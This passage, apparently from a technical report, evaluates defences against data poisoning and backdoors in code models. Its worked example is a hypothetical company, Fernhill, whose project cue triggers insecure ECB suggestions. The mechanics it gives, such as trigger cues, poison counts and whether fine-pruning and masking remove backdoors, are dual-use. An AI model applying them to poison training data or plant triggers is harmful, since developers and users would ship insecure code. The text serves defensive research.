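On GPT-2, fine-pruning almost completely stopped the model from suggesting the insecure option first. SSLv3 still came first 3.3% of the time, about the same as in the clean model. After data poisoning, fine-pruning also stopped the model from suggesting either insecure option first in non-targeted files. ECB still appeared among the first five suggestions in about 90% of targeted files, but the clean model had listed it there in all of them.

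Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of the data-poisoned GPT-2 models by about 2.4 percentage points. The share of cases without the right suggestion therefore rose by a third, from 7.2% to 9.6%. All the fine-pruned GPT-2 models had accuracies between 90.2% and 90.5%, whatever the attack, so a clean model would probably lose about as much. This makes fine-pruning unattractive as a routine precaution.

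After data poisoning, pruning and fine-tuning lowered Pythia's accuracy by about seven points and left much of its backdoor in place. SSLv3 was still the top suggestion in 33.3% of targeted files and only 1.3% of others, so the attack remained quite precise. Pythia had very few hidden units, so it may have had little unused capacity to prune. The 2020 study does not show whether pruning or fine-tuning had the larger effect.

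Results from EliBadCode suggest that fine-tuning on clean data is not enough by itself. In Sun, Chen and colleagues' tests on two classification tasks, the attacks still succeeded more than 92% of the time after such training. When the researchers inserted the recovered trigger into 20% of the training examples and labeled those examples correctly, success rates fell from between 93% and 100% to between 0.2% and 16.2%. The abstract gives an average accuracy loss of 0.01% for one group of defect-detection models, but the detailed results show a loss of about 1.2 percentage points.

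The repair was less complete for code search, in which the attacker tries to move malicious code up the list of results. The attack had raised the malicious code from around the middle of the list to roughly the top 10%, and the repair lowered it only to about the top 25%. Sun, Chen and colleagues also report removing a backdoor from StarCoder, a much larger model, but the backdoor's trigger was again an artificial name.

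This method could be adapted to repair a project backdoor. If the cue test reveals a problem with Fernhill's import, the developer already has the trigger and can skip the search. The developer could then fine-tune the model on secure code that contains the import, along with ordinary code to preserve accuracy. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their language-switching backdoor by training the model against the planted output. No published study appears to have tried such training on a backdoor tied to a project's ordinary text.

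Newer methods aim to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on internal mechanisms that different backdoors may share, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines whether unlearning known triggers can help remove unknown ones. Matsuoka cites work that made backdoors easier to remove by using targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal values instead of its input text. If a project backdoor shares components with normal behaviour, as Lasnier and colleagues found for language switching, removing those components could also damage ordinary suggestions.

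After any repair, the developer should run the cue test again on tasks not used in the repair. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the original *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect without removing it. If none of 100 independent answers to the new tasks is insecure, the true rate of insecure answers could still be about 3%.

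## What limits the damage if poisoned files get through?

For the attack on Fernhill to succeed, poisoned files must enter the training data, and the model must learn to associate Fernhill with ECB. Later, a Fernhill cue must appear in the text the model reads, and someone must accept the insecure code. Preventing any one of these steps stops the attack. Model developers control the training data and method, while Fernhill can hide its cues from the model and check the code the model returns.

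### Keeping track of training files

A provenance record identifies where a training file came from and exactly what it contained. It helps someone who has found one poisoned file trace others, but it doesn't keep poisoned files out of the training data. For each repository in The Stack v3, Hugging Face records the owner, the name and the commit, which is the saved version that the crawler copied. In the full collection, Hugging Face also lists every repository that contains an identical copy of a file, and groups near-duplicates together. An investigator who found one file aimed at Fernhill could use these records to find its copies and the owner's other repositories.

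The crawler did not collect commit histories, so the records don't show who wrote each line or how a file changed. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, keeps these histories. *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) explains that the archive derives each file's identifier from its contents, so an altered file gets a different identifier. According to *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026), archiving a repository again leaves its earlier snapshots untouched. An attacker therefore can't destroy the evidence by cleaning up a repository if the archive copied the poisoned files first.

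Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) described the older collection in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* and published these identifiers for StarCoder 2's source files. Anyone who downloads the files later can check that each one still matches its identifier. A fixed snapshot like this prevents an attacker from swapping in a poisoned version after the curators review the data.

The review must also look for insecure code, such as a file that selects ECB, because antivirus scans are designed to find malware. Lozhkov and colleagues scanned their data for known malware with an antivirus program and removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total. They also deleted 22,066 source files before training at developers' request. Deleting chosen repositories is therefore practical, but deleting a poisoned file after training does not change a model that was already trained on it.

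### Limiting each contributor's share

A developer could also limit how much code any one account supplies. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this limit should be a fixed amount, not a percentage. Even one millionth of the training version of The Stack v3 is 4.9 million tokens, more than ten times as much text as the 250 documents they used to plant a gibberish backdoor. Such limits do not seem to be common. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes existing code collections as combining language detection, screening of licences and metadata, removal of generated or sensitive content, and near-deduplication.

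A low limit on the number of files accepted from each account would discard much of the code from large, legitimate projects. Limiting only files that involve particular security contexts, such as choosing an encryption mode, would discard less. If a developer accepted at most 20 such files from each account, an attacker with 800 insecure examples would need 40 accounts. That makes the attack more work but doesn't prevent it, because new accounts are easy to create.

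Attackers can buy stars to get past a filter that favours popular repositories. Filtering by stars can also make training data less diverse and lead to worse results, according to *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024).

Developers might also limit the damage by putting all of an account's files in the same training batch. A model learns in steps, updating once on each batch of examples. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, the attack needed more poison samples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate updates. But the effect appeared only when poison made up a large part of a batch, and nobody seems to have tried it as a defence.

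Deduplication can also reduce an attacker's share of the training data. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the files they collected were exact copies, and their search for near-duplicates removed another 6%. Removing near-duplicates can interfere with a targeted attack even if the attacker's base files are new to the collection. An insecure example and its contrast example are almost identical, so the developer will usually keep only one.

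It also matters which copy the developer keeps. Huang and colleagues preferred the copy with the most stars and the latest commit, whereas Hugging Face, as its last tie-breaker, keeps the copy from the oldest repository. The oldest copy is safer because an altered copy normally appears after the original.

### Removing headers and personal data

Model developers remove some project cues for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Huang and colleagues found copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of code files and deleted them as repetitive text that might hurt the model's performance. They also replaced names, passwords and e-mail addresses with placeholders. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* strips licence headers from its repository files, but in its records of code changes it only excludes licence blocks from the loss, so those blocks can still act as cues.

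Lozhkov and colleagues redacted StarCoder 2's training data with StarPII, a model that finds personal data such as names, e-mail addresses and passwords. Hugging Face used the same tool for the training version of The Stack v3 and lists no separate step for removing copyright headers. StarPII may leave a company name such as Fernhill in a copyright notice. Redaction also depends on which version of a dataset a developer uses. The full version of The Stack v3 is unredacted, and Hugging Face says the original Software Heritage files behind StarCoder 2's training data are too.

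Poison files can still do harm after a cue is removed from them. Suppose the copyright line was the only cue in the 800 insecure examples from the earlier worked count. Without it, nothing distinguishes those examples from the contrast examples and the clean files, so the model would learn an insecure rate of about 32% for every project, like the predictor that ignored the cue. Fernhill's rate would be much lower than under the targeted attack, where it is close to 100%, but every other project's rate would rise from 4% to 32%. The vendor's ordinary tests would be more likely to reveal a problem of that size.

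If every redacted author line contains the same placeholder, the model could associate ECB with author lines in general, which many projects have. *CIDR* (2026) describes a collection of industrial source code in which each author instead has one consistent pseudonym. A poisoned model could learn to associate a developer's pseudonym with ECB, but the developer's own files contain the real name, so they shouldn't trigger the behaviour.

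None of these steps removes imports. CIDR's curators redact only comments and text strings in code files, and deliberately leave names and program structure intact. A code model needs imports to learn which functions belong to which library and to write import lines. In the 2020 experiments, the targeted SSLv3 attacks worked on Pythia even though it was not given comments, which shows that an attacker can succeed using the cues that remain.

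Developers could go further and replace each repository's internal module names with random ones, while keeping the names of public libraries. This would remove the name fernhill_core from an attacker's files before the model trains on them. It would not help if Fernhill had published the module as a library. No published experiment appears to have tested this defense.

### Training methods that limit a few files' influence

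*Differential privacy* limits how much any one file can change the result of training. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that are the same except that one has an extra file. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

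and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the extra file makes little difference, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

The usual method works on the *gradient*, the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's loss on a file. At each step, the developer calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each file in the batch $B$, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise $z$ to the total:

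$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right).$$

The limit stops one file from causing a large change, and the noise hides the small change that remains.

The guarantee weakens quickly as poison files are added. Suppose the chance of an ECB suggestion at Fernhill, over the randomness of both training and generation, is 4% without poison. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and ignoring $\delta$, one poison file can raise it to at most $e \times 4\%$, or about 11%, and three can raise it to at most about 80%. With four, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing that 800 files could at most double the rate would take an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0009, and therefore an enormous amount of noise. These are worst-case limits, and the real effect could be much smaller. A developer could also treat all files from one account as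 a single unit, so that 800 files from an attacker's account would count as one.

*Partition-and-vote* training divides the accounts into groups and trains a separate model on each group's files, so each account can affect only one model. The models then vote on each suggestion, and the completion with the most votes wins. If $n_s$ models vote for CBC and $n_e$ for ECB, an attacker who controls fewer than $(n_s - n_e)/2$ models cannot make ECB win. With 100 models and a vote of 90 to 10, CBC still wins 51 to 49 after the attacker changes 39 votes. To force a tie, the attacker needs accounts in at least 40 groups. If the data were divided by file instead, 800 poison files could reach every model and the guarantee would be lost, although eight files per model might be too few to plant the backdoor.

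Both methods reduce accuracy because they also limit what a model can learn from clean files. A library that appears in only 800 files may have no more influence than 800 poisoned files. Differential privacy also requires extra computation to handle each file's gradient separately. If partition-and-vote training split The Stack v3 among 100 models, each would train on about 49 billion tokens, half of what Hu and colleagues used for their small agents. The provider would also have to run all 100 models for each suggestion. Voting suits a short choice, such as an encryption mode, better than a whole function, which every model might write differently.

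Schuster and colleagues cite differential privacy as a way to keep rare features in the training data from influencing a model, but did not test it. No developer of a large code model appears to have adopted either method, and no published experiment appears to have tested either against project-specific poisoning. Neither would protect against someone who alters the weights after training.

### Hiding the project from the model

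Fernhill can remove the cue before its code reaches the model, without the model developer's help. A small program between the editor and the model could delete the copyright line, rename fernhill_core to app, and change the path fernhill_core/payments/crypto.py to app/payments/crypto.py. It would then restore the original names in the model's reply. For a coding agent, the program would have to make these changes in everything the agent reads, as in the cue test, and reverse them in the agent's commands.

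If masking works perfectly, a poisoned model should behave in Fernhill as it does in any other project. For the GPT-2 model that Schuster and colleagues poisoned by fine-tuning, ECB would almost never be the top suggestion. For their data-poisoned model, it would still be the top suggestion in about 22% of files, because that backdoor also affected other projects. Masking could also miss cues that contain no names, such as basicRAT's comment layout. Running the code through a common formatter would remove some of these cues, but a formatting style can itself be a trigger.

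Nobody appears to have measured how masking a project's identity affects completion quality. Hu and colleagues claim that removing ordinary paths would make an agent less useful, but they report no test of this. Sapronov and Glukhov removed cues only from the surrounding files. Masking should reduce quality little for a private module that the model has never seen. It may reduce quality more for Fernhill's published client library, because the model may know from training how to use its functions.

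The replacement names should still be descriptive. Yu and colleagues found that models wrote less secure code when a security check had a neutral name. The program should therefore replace "fernhill" but keep words such as "payments", "crypto" and "check_permission". Fernhill could measure how much the replacements worsen the model's code by running the tasks from its cue test with the real cues and with neutral text, then comparing how many solutions work.

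### Checking the code, whatever caused it

Hu and colleagues argue that filters for training data would need near-perfect recall, since a small amount of poison can be enough. Fernhill can more easily control a check on the finished code. It could use static analysis to find every call that creates a cipher and reject any change that selects ECB.

This rule applies whether a poisoned model suggested ECB, a clean model copied it from an old file, or a programmer typed it by mistake. Fernhill needs no access to the weights or the training data, and the rule still works if the company later switches to another model. If Fernhill also runs the rule on its existing code and fixes what it finds, agents will have fewer bad examples to copy. The main drawback is having to handle exceptions, such as code that must read data from an old system.

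The ban on ECB would miss a suggestion that selects CBC, an acceptable mode, but uses a fixed starting value, so that two records that begin with the same blocks have the same encrypted beginning. Fernhill could add another rule for that. It would be much harder to write a rule for a function that returns the wrong customer's record, because the code may contain nothing that is forbidden everywhere. The ban would also miss other weaknesses that Schuster and colleagues list as ones an attacker could choose, including off-by-one errors and incomplete handling of special characters.

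A *secure-by-default library* removes the choice. Fernhill's security team could write one function that encrypts a record and sets the mode and starting value itself. A rule could forbid other code from calling AES directly, so only this function would need expert review. Makers of public libraries can protect many more people this way. According to Schuster and colleagues, some of Python's client functions used SSLv3 by default before 2016. The option named SSLv23 now excludes both SSLv2 and SSLv3. However, developers have to rewrite old code to use a new library, and they sometimes need options that a simple function doesn't offer.

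Reviewers can look for flaws that no rule describes, but a model's high confidence in a suggestion isn't a reliable sign of poisoning. Clean models are often almost certain about common code, and when Schuster and colleagues mixed safe completions into the poison for an attack on all projects, the model's confidence in the insecure suggestion stayed around 50% instead of reaching 100%. A second model can help with the review, preferably one trained on different data, because two models trained on The Stack v3 could have learned the same backdoor from the same files.

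### Restricting what agents can do

Insecure code usually causes harm only after someone has accepted and released it, but an agent can do so as soon as it runs a command. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and running them in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. They also suggest lists of allowed actions, human approval for risky commands, and classifiers that screen actions before they run. They did not test these defences against their backdoor.

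If Fernhill's sandbox allowed connections only to approved servers, the planted command could not download the attacker's script, regardless of what text triggered it. If a harmful script ran anyway, it could not read customer records or passwords that the agent wasn't permitted to use. But these restrictions make agents slower and less useful. An agent that sets up servers has to download software, so someone must maintain the list of approved sources, and people who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them.

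Permissions can protect the checks that should catch ECB, though they won't stop an agent from writing ECB into a file it is allowed to edit. Fernhill's agent should not be able to change the rule against ECB, approve its own work or release that work to customers.

### Comparing the defences

In the table, "No" means that no published test against project-specific poisoning appears to exist. The detectors and fine-pruning are included for comparison.

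| Defence | Link it breaks | Main cost or weakness | Tested against project-specific poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and fixed snapshots | Entry, if reviewers find the poison | Review work and older code | No |
| Limits on each account | Entry | Lost honest code; attackers can open more accounts | No |
| Near-deduplication | Entry | Misses poison made from new files | No |
| Statistical detectors | Entry | Many false alarms | Yes; they flagged 18–90% of clean files |
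| Removing headers and personal data | Learning | Imports remain; poison may affect everyone | Partly; attacks worked on Pythia, which ignores comments |
| Differential privacy | Learning | Slower training and lower accuracy | No |
| Partition-and-vote training | Learning | Many models, each with less data | No |
| Fine-pruning | Learning, by weakening the association afterwards | Lower accuracy | Yes; it worked well on GPT-2 but only partly on Pythia |
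| Neutral names at use | Presence of the cue | Unknown effect on quality | No |
| Rule against ECB | Acceptance | Misses other flaws | No, but it does not depend on the cause |
| Secure-by-default library | Acceptance | Rewriting code; fewer options | No |
| Human or second-model review | Acceptance | Time; subtle flaws can slip through | No |
| Restricted agent permissions | Acceptance, by blocking harmful actions | Slower work; insecure code can still pass | No |
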